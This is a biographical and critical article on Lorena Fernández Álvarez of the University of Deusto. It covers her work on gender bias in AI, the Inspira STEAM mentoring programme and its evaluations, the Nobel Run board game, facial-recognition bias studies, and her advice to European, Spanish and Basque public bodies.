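# Lorena Fernández Álvarez: computer engineer, director of digital communication at the University of Deusto and writer on gender bias in AI

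## Training, career at Deusto and the turn to algorithmic bias

Lorena Fernández Álvarez is a Spanish computer engineer at the University of Deusto, a Jesuit university with campuses in Bilbao and San Sebastián. She directs the university's digital communication and heads its artificial intelligence committee. Outside Deusto, she is known mainly for explaining how AI systems reproduce gender bias. According to Fordham University's 2026 profile, *Lorena Fernández Álvarez*, she serves on the European Commission's Gendered Innovations expert group, has co-authored a book on AI for general readers and speaks weekly on a Bilbao radio programme.

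Public bodies in Spain also consult her. In February 2026 she appeared before a committee of the Basque Parliament, as reported in the University of Deusto's *Deusto shares its expert insight with the Basque Parliament* (2026). By July she belonged to a working group on women and AI at Spain's AI supervision agency, according to the University of Deusto's *Deusto takes part in the Spanish Agency...* (2026). She mostly cites other people's experiments, which she explains to readers without technical training and uses to draw a social conclusion, so her argument depends on the quality of those studies.

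### The terms she works with

Machine learning software derives its rules from patterns in example data. In the older approach, a programmer who wanted to block junk mail would list suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer supplies thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk, and the software works out which features go with which mark. Nobody writes the resulting rules, so nobody has read and approved them. In *¿Puede la tecnología ser machista?* ("Can technology be sexist?"), Fernández Álvarez (2021) argues that when a biased society produces the data, the technology strengthens the bias. A system that learns from skewed examples would understandably reproduce the skew, but only measurement can settle whether it makes the skew worse.

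Algorithmic bias refers to systematic errors or unequal results in a computer system that disadvantage a group of people. Errors that affect everyone at random do not count as bias. In *Artificial intelligence with perspective*, published on a European Union platform for digital skills, Vicuña (2025) warns that algorithmic biases can amplify existing inequalities, but adds that they also make those inequalities visible.

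Intersectionality is the idea that gender, race, age, class and other categories combine, so that a person in several of them can face a disadvantage that doesn't appear when each category is examined alone. Suppose a face recognition program is tested on 100 women and makes no mistakes on the 80 who are light-skinned but fails on half of the 20 who are dark-skinned. Its error rate is 10 per cent for women as a whole, which may look tolerable, but 50 per cent for dark-skinned women. A tester who reports results only by gender will miss the higher rate. In the chapter, Fernández writes a little more loosely that a person with many oppressed identities will suffer multiple oppressions, which could mean simply that the disadvantages add up.

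A gender perspective in research means asking from the start of a project whether sex or gender could affect its questions, data, design or results. In *El duro camino de las mujeres en la ciencia*, a conversation with Castañeda Sepúlveda and Cortés Vela, Fernández complains that people have found most known cases of biased technology "reactively", after the system was already running and had begun to fail someone. She wants researchers to ask the question while they are still thinking the project up, and believes it applies to almost all projects in science and technology. The National University of Colombia hosted the conversation online in June, evidently of 2021, judging by the events she mentions as recent.

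The leaky pipeline is a metaphor for the loss of girls and women from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM, or STEAM when the arts are included) at successive stages, from school to senior posts. Fernández describes the pipe as having many holes, among them low confidence, a shortage of role models, stereotypes about scientists and the expectations of families and teachers. She says these can combine, so no single remedy is enough. She also objects that the metaphor can suggest there is something wrong with the girls, when she thinks the fault lies in their surroundings. She uses her own image, the "glass corridor", to describe how children are steered towards certain subjects while believing they are choosing freely.

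To show the size of the problem, she cites the fall in women's share of students enrolling in computing in Spain, from 30.12 per cent in 1985–86 to 13.17 per cent in 2018–19. The drop is striking, but it does not strictly measure leakage, which is the loss of women from one generation as it moves from school to work. The Spanish figures compare different generations at the same point of entry. The share could also have fallen without a fall in the number of women, if the number of men rose faster. The figures do show that the imbalance in Spanish computing was not disappearing over time.

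### Degrees and posts

According to *Fernández, Lorena (1982- )*, an archive entry from the Bilbao cultural centre Azkuna Zentroa, Fernández was born in 1982 and has a degree in computer engineering and a master's in information security. Cortés Vela, introducing her to the Colombian audience, said the master's was from Deusto. Neither degree is dated. Fordham University also lists specialised training in AI ethics, without a year or a school. The older biographies do not mention this training, so she probably took it after she had begun to speak on the subject.

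Fernández has shared one memory about what led her to engineering. As a child she loved the construction toy Meccano, but the set belonged to her cousin, and she says she almost had to steal it from him to play with it. She tells the story to make a point about which toys adults give to which children, and it would be unwise to read much more into it.

Her career at Deusto is better documented, though unevenly. By May 2019 she was director of digital identity and a member of the university's interdisciplinary platform for research on gender. She was still listed as director of digital identity in the European Commission report of November 2020, in her 2021 chapter and in the Colombian conversation. An undated Spanish biography, *Lorena Fernández Álvarez*, calls her director of digital communication, as do the Azkuna Zentroa entry and the Fordham profile. The change therefore came after June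 2021 and no later than 2026. No announcement of it has surfaced, and it is unclear whether Deusto gave her a different job or renamed the one she had.

There is also no published job description. The best clue to her work is the university's events calendar, which has a page of notices titled *All posts by Lorena Fernández*. Notices from the autumn of 2019 include a silent gathering against violence against women, a visit to the Sanctuary of Loyola, a lecture by an IBM engineer and the presentation of a survey on digital tools in personnel departments. Notices from May 2020 announce twenty-minute concerts by members of the university, broadcast on its Instagram account on Thursday evenings. This suggests that she is responsible for the university's public channels, but the evidence is thin, since a name on a calendar entry shows little more than whose account someone used.

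Alongside the post, she has taken part in European projects on equality in research. The undated biography lists her in the core group of Gearing Roles, a project on changing gender roles in research institutions funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. Fordham University lists her as a participant in RE-WIRING, which is part of the successor programme, Horizon Europe. These projects are about institutions and careers. Neither her appointments nor her degrees make her a specialist in building machine learning systems, and her biographers do not present her as one.

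Her first recorded national distinction dates from the same period. On 27 May 2019 Deusto announced that the Instituto de Fomento Ocupacional (FOC) had named her one of the six women it considered most influential in technology in Spain. According to the University of Deusto's *Lorena Fernández recognised as one of the most influencing women in technology* (2019), the award recognised effort and dedication in the sector and success in overcoming the barriers women face there. The notice does not describe how the institute chose the six women or measured influence, but the award is good evidence that she was already a public figure in Spanish technology by 2019.

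### The AI committee

Deusto describes the committee, also called a commission, as the body that defines and coordinates the university's strategy on AI in teaching, research and management. It trains staff and students, sets good practice and supports people who are starting to use the tools. The university's *Artificial Intelligence at Deusto University* names members including Fernández, the heads of the digital innovation and information technology units, the head of the AI area within information technology, and Pablo Garaizar, a lecturer and researcher in the engineering faculty. The committee appears to be an administrative body rather than a research group, since so many of its members are heads of service.

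It is uncertain when the committee began or when Fernández took charge of it. The earliest dated record of her as its head is a notice in the University of Deusto's *All posts by mmartine@deusto.es* for her public talk on the evening of 13 November 2025. The talk was about the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit software with human qualities it does not have.

The main document in the committee's field predates that notice. It is a short statement of the university's position on the use of AI, version 1.1, dated March 2024 (University of Deusto, 2024). The statement carries the contact address that the committee now uses, but it names no author or committee, so Fernández cannot be credited with drafting it.

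Under four general principles, everyone at the university must disclose their use of AI, understand and accept its risks, respect privacy and data protection, and use AI only when the use justifies the environmental cost. More detailed duties differ by activity. Students and teachers may not use AI-generated text word for word and must review, rework or supplement it. They must also check AI output against traditional sources, and examiners may test whether students understand the material and can defend it. Researchers must also review, rework or supplement what AI produces, but the rules don't explicitly ban them from using it word for word. The university promises to record and supervise its own uses of AI.

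The University of Deusto's *Posicionamiento de la Universidad de Deusto respecto al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2024) covers bias, the subject for which Fernández is known, only briefly. The Spanish original requires teachers, researchers and other staff to try to avoid bias as far as possible throughout their work. The English translation omits this duty for researchers, because their clause under the heading "Biases" mistakenly repeats the previous one, about engaging actively with their work. The university does not define bias, mention gender or prescribe a test, so a lecturer who wanted to comply would have to look elsewhere for instructions. However, this is a statement of principles, and in its last section Deusto promises procedures for putting them into practice and keeping them up to date.

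Training is the part of the strategy for which there are figures. In the 2024–25 academic year, 580 students took a free online course on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Its six 90-minute sessions began with the technical foundations of language models, then covered how to converse and study with them, and ended with ethical and legal questions. Deusto then made the recordings public. The University of Deusto's *Deusto is offering an open-access course...* (2025) presents the course as part of the strategy that the committee promotes. The 580 figure is for attendance, and Deusto did not say alongside it whether the students later used the tools differently.

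### From social networks to algorithmic bias

Fernández worked on other subjects before bias in AI. Since 2009 she has had a section on new technologies on the radio station Cadena SER. In 2012 she co-wrote a chapter on good practice for university students and teachers in the use of technology and social networks, in a book on the social responsibility of universities (pp. 197–232). The subject is close to what one would expect from someone in charge of a university's digital identity. Nothing in the chapter's entry in science.eus' *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Lorena Fernández Álvarez* suggests that it dealt with gender. In 2016 she published a book of 60 photographs and 60 stories by various contributors, which was sold to pay for the transport of children in the Philippines.

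Fernández's listed publications address gender from 2017, when she co-wrote a work on INSPIRA, a school programme that uses mentors to encourage girls towards science and technology and was later called Inspira STEAM. The website science.eus also lists her 2020 article on the programme in the journal *Investigaciones feministas*, about role models and the confidence gap. She was also a member of Doce Miradas, a collective that campaigns for equality between women and men and won a Basque journalism prize in 2018. She had therefore been working on women's place in technology for at least two years, and probably longer, when she turned to AI bias.

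The earliest dated sign of Fernández's turn to algorithmic bias is a talk scheduled for 2 November 2019 at Maker Faire Bilbao, a festival for people who build things, though she may have spoken on the subject before. The 45-minute talk was to cover both bias in artificial intelligence and Inspira STEAM. In November 2020, the European Commission published a report on gender in research, to which she contributed as a member of the expert group.

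Fernández must have been working on her chapter about whether technology can be sexist at about the time the Commission report was being finished. The volume is dated 2020 on its title page and 2021 in its copyright notice, and she refers in it to 2020 as the present year. Her sources also include the Gendered Innovations project, which the expert group existed to update and expand. The two texts are better read as products of the same period of work than as separate stages.

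She does not explain, in the chapter or the Colombian conversation, why she took up the subject. She came closest in the conversation, when she told Castañeda Sepúlveda and Cortés Vela that she worked on artificial intelligence mainly through the European Commission, and that her other concern was to give children role models close to home at an early age. Mentoring girls may have led her to ask what happens to technology when women are absent from its design, a connection she makes in her arguments. The expert group could equally have brought her to AI, and she may already have belonged to it when she spoke at Maker Faire. The order in which the subjects appeared fits either explanation.

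## Mentoring, a board game, radio and public talks

Inspira STEAM, the school mentoring programme, began in 2016 at Deusto's Faculty of Engineering. Mari Luz Guenaga, a vice-dean there, heads it. Fernández is one of its mentors and co-wrote a paper on its results.

### How the mentoring works

Women who work in science and technology mentor pupils of about 10 to 12 in schools, in six one-hour sessions spread over several weeks. As Guenaga Gómez and Fernández Álvarez explain in *Inspira STEAM* (2020), the organisers chose the last year of Spanish primary school because children between 11 and 13 are deciding what they like and what they feel capable of. The sessions take place in school hours because many families have no access to activities outside those hours. New mentors first take eight hours of training. Schools pay only for the pupils' workbooks.

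The whole class meets for the first and last sessions. In the four sessions between them, the girls work with a female mentor and the boys work separately, in groups of fewer than 15. These four sessions cover stereotypes, technical professions, women in science past and present, and the links between technology and the pupils' own interests, according to *The Impact of Female Role Models Leading a Group Mentoring Program* (Guenaga, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2022). The organisers accept that separating the sexes is controversial, but argue that girls speak more freely among themselves and that pretending society treats both sexes alike does not help children.

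Fernández told Castañeda Sepúlveda and Cortés Vela that the mentoring takes several sessions because, after a single talk, children do not yet trust the visitor enough to ask what is really on their minds. She said the questions may only start in the third session. When she mentored at her old secondary school, pupils asked whether she had friends, which she took as a sign of how they imagined a woman scientist.

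Fernández does not want the mentors to seem exceptional. She said that a girl may not find it attractive that Marie Skłodowska-Curie died of her discovery. She prefers living examples such as Diana Trujillo, the Colombian aerospace engineer who narrated a Mars landing in Spanish, and she says women have the right to be mediocre now and then. A girl who thinks science is only for the brilliant will rule herself out, and an ordinary engineer who went to the same school is good evidence that it isn't.

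The programme had 17 mentors in its first year. In its third year, 2018–19, 159 women mentored 2,078 girls and 2,062 boys in the Basque Country, and it has since spread to other Spanish regions. The University of Deusto said in February 2026 that more than 3,000 women had volunteered over ten years, and that schools request more mentors every year than are available.

Fernández objects to mentors having to volunteer their time. She described a "constant fight" to get employers to give them the hours, so that the women's work at least gets some recognition. Women, she said, have to take on the burden of changing a situation that holds them back. By 2019–20, only 18 men had joined the 250 female mentors. Deusto's response is the Inspira STEAM Commitment, whose signatories cover the time and cost of their staff's mentoring. Guenaga presented it to the Basque Parliament in 2026, but the university's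 account does not give the number of signatories, so it is hard to tell how far employers have met Fernández's demand.

### What the evaluations found

For the 2020 paper, Guenaga Gómez and Fernández Álvarez used questionnaires that pupils and mentors filled in after the last session, along with what mentors told them during training and at closing events. About 1,760 pupils in the Basque Country, half of them girls, answered the questionnaires, as did 381 pupils in Catalonia, Madrid and Cádiz and 71 of the 159 Basque mentors.

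The girls gave an average score of 3.8 out of 4 when asked whether a woman can be a good scientist or technologist, but 2.82 when asked whether they themselves could be. The paper describes a five-point questionnaire and does not explain why the scores are out of 4. The mentors were pleased with the programme but rated their own performance lowest. The paper attributes the same lack of confidence to both groups.

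The gap in the girls' answers is large, but the two questions are not parallel. One good woman scientist is enough to justify a yes to the first. The second, as worded in the questionnaire, asks an 11-year-old whether she could be a "very good" one. A girl who thinks she is average at school could agree with the first and hesitate over the second without contradicting herself, and so could a boy asked about men and then about himself. The authors do not compare the gap with the boys' answers in their discussion, so it is unclear how much of it is related to gender.

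The paper also cannot show that mentoring changed anything, because nobody questioned the pupils beforehand and there was no comparison group. It names the lack of an experiment as its main limitation, but also says that the mentors strengthen the girls' confidence, which its data cannot establish.

The 2022 study was a much better test. Fernández did not co-write it, but Pablo Garaizar, her colleague on the AI committee, did. In ten schools, some classes took the programme while others had ordinary lessons and took it later. Pupils answered questionnaires before and after. The schools decided which classes went first, so the groups were not random, and only about half of the 600 pupils completed both rounds.

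| Measure | Girls in the programme | Girls still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to technology (1 to 7) | 5.06 → 5.39 | 5.26 → 5.22 |
| Confidence in mathematics (1 to 4) | 2.91 → 2.98 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
| Agreement with gender stereotypes (1 to 4) | 1.59 → 1.53 | 1.59 → 1.49 |
| Share of career wishes in technical jobs with few women | 10.5% → 11.1% | 8.1% → 9.4% |

The girls' attitude to technology improved by a third of a point. Part of this gain came from statements such as knowing a relative who uses technology at work, which measure what a girl has noticed more than her own interest in technology. But the girls also became more interested in jobs that use technology. Both girls and boys could afterwards name more women who are well known in science. Confidence in mathematics barely changed, and agreement with stereotypes fell slightly more among the girls who were still waiting to take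 part.

Neither paper measures later choices of study, so career wishes are the closest evidence. Interest in engineering, computing and similar jobs rose by 0.6 points among girls in the programme and by 1.3 among girls still waiting to join. Boys in the programme turned away from non-technical careers much more than girls did, mostly towards making videos and games. Guenaga and colleagues conclude that the programme strengthened technical vocations and had a greater impact on girls, but their figures support this for attitudes and not for careers.

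Neither paper followed the pupils to the age at which they choose a degree. The first group, from 2016–17, would have reached it in about 2023, so the organisers could now check what those pupils chose. In a radio interview during the tenth edition, Guenaga pointed to how much remains to be done. She cited official Basque figures of 7.1 per cent female students in electricity and electronics and 15.1 per cent in computing and communications, according to the summary in Inspira STEAM's *International Women in Engineering Day*. These totals do not show whether the mentoring works, because they include many students who never had a mentor.

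### Glass corridors

Fernández told the Colombian audience that, almost more than promoting scientific careers, she wants children to decide freely what they will be. By that standard, enrolment may be the wrong thing to count. Her phrase "glass corridors" (*pasillos de cristal*) adapts the "glass ceiling", the unseen barrier that keeps women out of senior posts. A woman trying to rise may well notice that something has stopped her, but a child in a glass corridor meets no obstacle and so has no reason to suspect that anyone has steered her.

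In Fernández's account, the walls of the corridor are mostly small things, such as adults calling girls pretty and boys clever. Adults also tell girls that they will be better at the humanities than at science, and the girls come to believe it. At her niece's first communion, she said, about 80 per cent of the girls wanted to be teachers, the working women they saw every day. Her niece, who was watching a series with female firefighters, wanted to be a firefighter. Fernández rejects the idea that science simply rewards merit for the same reason, because it assumes that everyone has faced the same obstacles.

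Her main experimental evidence is a study in *Science* by Lin Bian and colleagues (2017), who told children about a very clever person of unstated sex and asked who it was. Fernández said that five-year-old girls thought of a woman and slightly older girls thought of a man. The figures in her own paper with Guenaga Gómez are less stark. At five, boys and girls each chose their own sex about 75 per cent of the time. From six, boys did so 65 per cent of the time and girls 48 per cent, so the older girls no longer favoured women but did not favour men either.

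The case for role models is similarly overstated. According to *The leaky pipeline of women in STEAM*, a post from GEARING Roles, the European project in which Fernández took part, Microsoft found that the number of girls interested in these fields almost doubles when they have a role model. Guenaga and colleagues give Microsoft's figures as 41 per cent with a role model and 26 per cent without, an increase of a little over half. A survey of this kind also does not show whether role models create the interest or interested girls find role models.

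The corridor is hard to detect in any one child, because a girl who freely prefers teaching and a girl whom others have steered towards it would describe their choice the same way. Researchers can only change the surroundings and see whether the choices change. The 2022 career figures come from one small attempt to do this, and the result for girls was weak.

Fernández insists that society needs fixing, not the girls. That is a little at odds with a programme whose founders set out to raise girls' confidence, and a critic could fairly object that it tries to fix the girls anyway. But boys also take part in the sessions, and she and Guenaga Gómez list work with families among the programme's main challenges, which partly answers the objection. She also argues that society should give more prestige to caring for others, so she is not asking every girl to become an engineer.

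### Nobel Run and the Matilda effect

Fernández wanted families to play Nobel Run together and absorb some of this argument almost without noticing. The game was her idea, according to Ioanna in *Patrocina Nobel Run en KICKSTARTER*, an appeal for backers. She developed it with Garaizar as part of Gearing Roles, and Iñigo Maestro illustrated it. Board Game Directory's *Nobel Run* gives 2022 as the year of publication.

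One to four players, aged 10 or over, each run a research team for about half an hour. On their turn, players add to their personal decks by spending the resources their cards produce on new cards from a shared pool of researchers, laboratory equipment, grants, and women scientists and inventors. Publishing papers, winning grants and hiring staff earn prestige points, and a player with 20 can win the Nobel Prize. Setbacks slow the players down. Fernández wanted the game to include impostor syndrome (the feeling of not deserving one's position) and the effect of caring duties on a career.

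*Nobel Run Stories* (Garaizar, Maestro and Fernández, 2022) recounts the lives of 23 women on the game's portrait cards and explains how each card's effect follows from its subject's life. Florence Nightingale's card gives data, because she used a statistical diagram to argue for better hygiene. Margaret Knight's card takes money from a rival, because a man stole her design for a paper-bag machine, argued that no woman could have produced it, and lost the dispute. Rosalind Franklin's card takes data from a rival, because Maurice Wilkins showed James Watson her X-ray photograph of DNA without her knowledge.

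Many of these stories illustrate the Matilda effect, in which men get the credit for women's discoveries. The name plays on the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert K. Merton's term for the way well-known scientists attract further resources and prizes. He took it from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says more will be given to those who have. Fernández likes to point out that Merton developed the idea with Harriet Zuckerman, whose name did not appear on the article, and only later acknowledged her part. The historian Margaret W. Rossiter saw that women were denied credit more often than men, and named the pattern after the American campaigner Matilda Joslyn Gage.

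Fernández's favourite case from her own profession is ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer. The captions to its photographs named the men but not the women, who were the machine's six programmers. When Kathy Kleiman asked about the women in the 1980s, she was told they were probably there as decoration.

Some of the retellings are oversimplified. Garaizar and colleagues write that Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize initially went to Pierre alone, until he confronted the Academy. In fact, Marie was left out of a nomination, and Pierre wrote on her behalf before the award. They also write that Martin Ryle shared the prize for the pulsars that Jocelyn Bell Burnell found as a doctoral student. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, received his share for the pulsars, but Ryle received his for a method of combining radio telescopes. The main injustices remain, but a game about giving proper credit should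 assign it accurately.

The rule for Franklin's card is also odd, because whoever plays it gains by robbing another player, and so acts more like Wilkins than Franklin. Players may find this instructive if they have heard the story, but otherwise they will see only a useful card. Whether they learn the story probably depends largely on having a parent or teacher at the table who has read the booklet.

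### Radio, writing and talks

Fernández told the Colombian audience that she often felt she was speaking to people who already agreed with her, and that she wanted to get out of this echo chamber. Her technology slot on "Hoy por Hoy Bilbao" suits that aim, because people listen to a local magazine programme for many reasons. The slot has run on Cadena SER since 2009, longer than any other part of her public work. The station also hosted her 2025 talk on the Eliza effect, according to the University of Deusto's *Cadena SER Aula Abierta series*.

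The equality collective Doce Miradas ("Twelve Gazes") won its prize for journalism, so it evidently reached readers too, but it is unclear how much of the writing was hers.

Fordham University credits Fernández with co-writing a book on AI for general readers but gives no title, year or co-authors, so its argument can't be compared with her other work. The book is separate from the Lilly Foundation's guide to science journalism, to which she contributed on the gender perspective (University of Deusto, 2023).

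Only one of her main talks survives in full, the one she gave for the National University of Colombia in June 2021. In it she discussed forgotten women scientists, then the leaky pipeline, then biased AI. To show that the Matilda effect persisted, she cited Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to some of the Covid-19 vaccines after years in which few people took her seriously. Fernández hoped Karikó would win a Nobel Prize the following year, and Karikó won one in 2023.

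The only source for her appearance at Maker Faire Bilbao in 2019 is the calendar notice, which does not outline an argument. Fordham's 2026 page has her biography but no title or summary of her talk there.

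## Advice to the European Commission, Spain's AI agency and the Basque Parliament

Fernández has advised three public bodies. The first was the European Commission, which she advised on facial recognition.

### The expert group on Gendered Innovations

Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, started the Gendered Innovations project in 2009 to collect cases in which attention to sex or gender had changed research results. The Commission published a first report with her in 2013 and later launched the expert group that Fernández joined. Mariya Gabriel, then the European commissioner for research, explained why in Kilden's *Seeking more European research that integrates a gender dimension*. The share of Horizon 2020 topics related to gender had risen to more than 36 per cent between 2017 and 2020, but funded projects still did little with the subject. Researchers needed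 to see how to apply the gender perspective the Commission was asking for.

Schiebinger chaired the group, and its report, "Gendered Innovations 2", came out on 25 November 2020. According to Deusto, the report had 24 authors. Its methods cover a project from setting priorities, through collecting and analysing data, to publishing results. The case studies range from health and transport to taxation and Covid-19. One of the AI case studies is on virtual assistants and chatbots, which companies have often given female names and voices.

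Fernández drafted the chapter on facial recognition for a European Commission report and helped design the method for analysing gender and intersectionality in machine learning, according to the University of Deusto's *Lorena Fernández participates in the European Commission report "Gendered Innovations 2"* (2020). It is hard to tell how much of the method is hers, since others contributed to it. The chapter reviews other people's experiments, including studies of dark-skinned women, make-up and gender transition.

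In 2021 Fernández told Castañeda Sepúlveda and Cortés Vela that AI developers need diverse data and diverse teams, and must also look at the models they choose. She added that a handful of companies should not dominate the industry, and she did not expect those companies to police themselves. Her example was Google, which had parted with two leaders of its AI ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, within three months. Fernández believed this happened because Gebru's research on the harms of AI threatened Google's business. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its security rules. Fernández concluded that governments had to step in, which helps to explain why she advises them.

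### Where facial recognition fails

People use "facial recognition" loosely for three different tasks. A detector finds a face in a picture. A classifier gives the face a label, such as "female". A recognition system in the strict sense tries to establish whose face it is. It turns the face into a list of numbers, compares the list with one made from a stored photograph, and accepts the match if the two are as close as the operator requires. A loose requirement makes the system more likely to mistake one person for another, and a strict one makes it more likely to reject the right person.

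Fernández's best-known example confuses detecting a face with classifying its gender. She says that Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was building an interactive mirror when she found that software from IBM, Microsoft and others did not recognise her because she was a black woman. But Buolamwini's trouble began with a generic program that failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She later tested how well the big companies' products told women from men.

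For that test, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person as female or male, and as lighter- or darker-skinned on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. They ran the portraits through three commercial classifiers. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on newer versions of the classifiers. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product labelled with the wrong sex.

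| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

The Face++ figures are an unusually clear example of intersectionality. Being a woman added 5.2 points to the error rate among lighter-skinned people. Darker skin added nothing among men, so a tester who looked only at men would have concluded that Face++ had no problem with skin colour. If the two effects had simply added up, darker-skinned women would have had an error rate of about 6 per cent, but the actual rate was 34.5 per cent.

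The study could not establish the cause of the gap it found, because the companies had not disclosed their training photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected a shortage of darker faces, having found that lighter faces made up about 80 per cent or more of two widely used public collections. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, altered the skin colour in photographs and found that it did not drive the errors. Their evidence suggested that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks did. They also found that a classifier treated lip and eye make-up as a strong sign of a woman. This fits Fernández's interest in make-up and suggests that the software had partly learned a convention about how women present themselves.

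Fernández said that the products improved enormously thanks to Buolamwini. The retest supports this for Microsoft and Face++, but IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent respectively. These higher rates suggest that public exposure had pushed the named companies to act. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, as Fernández noted, but it did so during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and cited mass surveillance and racial profiling. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender labels.

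None of this measured facial recognition in the strict sense, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested in 2019 with 189 algorithms and some 18 million photographs. It found that many algorithms mistook two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often in some ethnic groups as in others, and generally more often among women than men. But the algorithms differed widely, and some of the most accurate showed hardly any gap between groups when they searched a database. The claim that facial recognition generally works worse for dark-skinned women therefore fairly described many products of the time, but unequal error rates were not inherent in the technology.

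Fernández also told the Colombian audience that the software failed with transgender people. She explained that hormones change the face during transition, so the result depends heavily on which parts of the face the model uses. The system can reject the right person because their face no longer matches the stored photograph. Gayathri Mahalingam, Karl Ricanek and A. Midori Albert studied this problem in *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (2014), using more than a million images of 38 people. Comparing only the region around the eyes worked better than commercial systems that used the whole face. That supports Fernández's point, although 38 people is a small sample. The study also raised an ethical problem, because the images came from YouTube videos and some of the people in them did not know about the research.

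Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested commercial gender classifiers on Instagram photographs whose hashtags stated the person's gender (*How Computers See Gender*, 2019). The services classified women and men who were not transgender correctly about 98 per cent of the time, but labelled trans men as women up to 38 per cent of the time. They misclassified every non-binary person because they had only two labels. Better training photographs might reduce the errors for trans men but could not fix the missing labels for non-binary people, so Fernández was right to ask for scrutiny of the model as well as the data.

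### What the Commission did with the advice

Horizon Europe, which began in 2021, has a rule much like the one the experts wanted. Unless the Commission has exempted the topic, applicants must explain how they have taken sex or gender into account in the content of their research, and evaluators mark the answer as part of the project's scientific quality. This reversed the default under Horizon 2020, in which the Commission flagged the topics where gender mattered.

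The Commission had already put the gender dimension into its draft law for Horizon Europe in June 2018, more than two years before the experts published their report. Its factsheet about the report presented the gender dimension as an objective of the new programme, so the report seems to have supported an existing policy rather than started one. The report's clearest effect is on the guidance for applicants, where the Commission refers them to it for examples. That effect comes from the report as a whole, and there is no evidence that Fernández's chapter changed a rule, a funded project or a commercial product.

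The practical difficulty Gabriel described also seems to have lasted. A group working on equality in European research finished the European Commission's *Framework for the integration and evaluation of inclusive gender analysis* (2025) in December 2024, four years after the experts' report. Companies have been slower still to adopt this approach. According to the *D3.10 Report on an inclusive innovation system for the private sector*, which examined four public policies for encouraging it in business, uptake remains limited and the reasons for this have been poorly understood. The gap is serious for Fernández's subject because companies sell most facial recognition software and many never apply for a European research grant.

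Fernández takes part in RE-WIRING (Realising Girls' and Women's Inclusion, Representation and Empowerment), a Horizon Europe project on gender inequality in institutions. Utrecht University coordinates the project. Fordham University does not describe her role in it, so crediting her with any of the project's findings would be guesswork.

### The hearing in the Basque Parliament

Lore Martínez Axpe, a member for the left-wing, pro-independence opposition party EH Bildu, requested the Basque hearing. The University of Deusto reported on 3 February 2026 that the Committee on Industry, Energy Transition and Sustainability had heard six experts on the shortage of women technologists and its consequences for AI. Fernández and Guenaga spoke for Deusto. The others were Ainara Bilbao Eraña, Aitziber Lasa Iglesias, Olatz Arbelaitz Gallego and Marta Macho Stadler.

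Guenaga described Inspira STEAM and asked public authorities to make women in technology more visible. Fernández argued that a lack of diversity leads to algorithmic bias, and that systems built on human data and decisions end up automating exclusion unless someone monitors them from an inclusive perspective. She therefore called the shortage of women in development teams an ethical and operational risk that makes digital tools less reliable.

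"Operational" was a shrewd word to use before an industry committee, because even a company indifferent to equality has a reason to care if its product fails many of its customers. *Gender Shades* is good evidence for that part of the claim, since three companies were selling classifiers that failed a large group of people. It is weaker evidence that the make-up of the teams was to blame, as Buolamwini and Gebru did not compare products by the number of women who built them. A mixed team may be more likely to think of testing darker-skinned women separately, but a team of men required to do so would have found the same errors. The wider evidence on diverse teams is relevant to Fernández's general argument about technology.

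She closed by comparing technology to a photograph, in which someone chooses the angle, the light and what to leave out. She hoped that the "coded gaze" of algorithms, Buolamwini's term for how the priorities of a system's builders shape what it sees, would not exclude half of society. "Half of society" goes further than Buolamwini's figures, which show that lighter-skinned women fared far better than darker-skinned women and, with two of the three products, better than darker-skinned men.

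Deusto reported no motion, vote or promise of money after the hearing. Committees hear experts to inform their members, who don't have to act on what they hear, so the lack of a decision doesn't suggest that they rejected her argument. The hearing shows her access to politicians but, so far, no effect on policy.

### AESIA's working group on women and AI

AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, had committed to working on gender bias before Fernández's group existed. On 5 March 2026 it signed an agreement with the Institute for Women, part of Spain's equality ministry. AESIA agreed to warn about high-risk systems, share documents, organise technical tests and train its staff in equality, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA se alía con el Instituto de las Mujeres* (2026). "High-risk" is a category in European law that covers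 uses such as recruitment and access to education. The two bodies also agreed to work together in AESIA's new Ideas Lab.

The lab opened in A Coruña on 9 April, and the first of four themes for its first year is the effect of AI on women's image and dignity. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026) sets two aims under that theme, to stop AI from amplifying gender bias and to protect women from manipulated images and digital violence. The second aim concerns a different problem from the one Fernández studied for the Commission, because a program that produces a convincing fake nude does what its user wants, whereas *Gender Shades* dealt with software that makes mistakes.

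Each working group has a director and co-director who lead the writing, a rapporteur who prepares the document, and a set of experts, according to AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio* (2026). The lab's Advisory Committee proposes the experts, and its reports are not binding. Fernández belongs to the "Women and AI" group but is not on that committee. The committee has 27 members, 15 of them women, and the head of the Institute for Women is a permanent observer, according to AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026). No list of the working group's members was found, so it is unclear whether Fernández leads any of the drafting.

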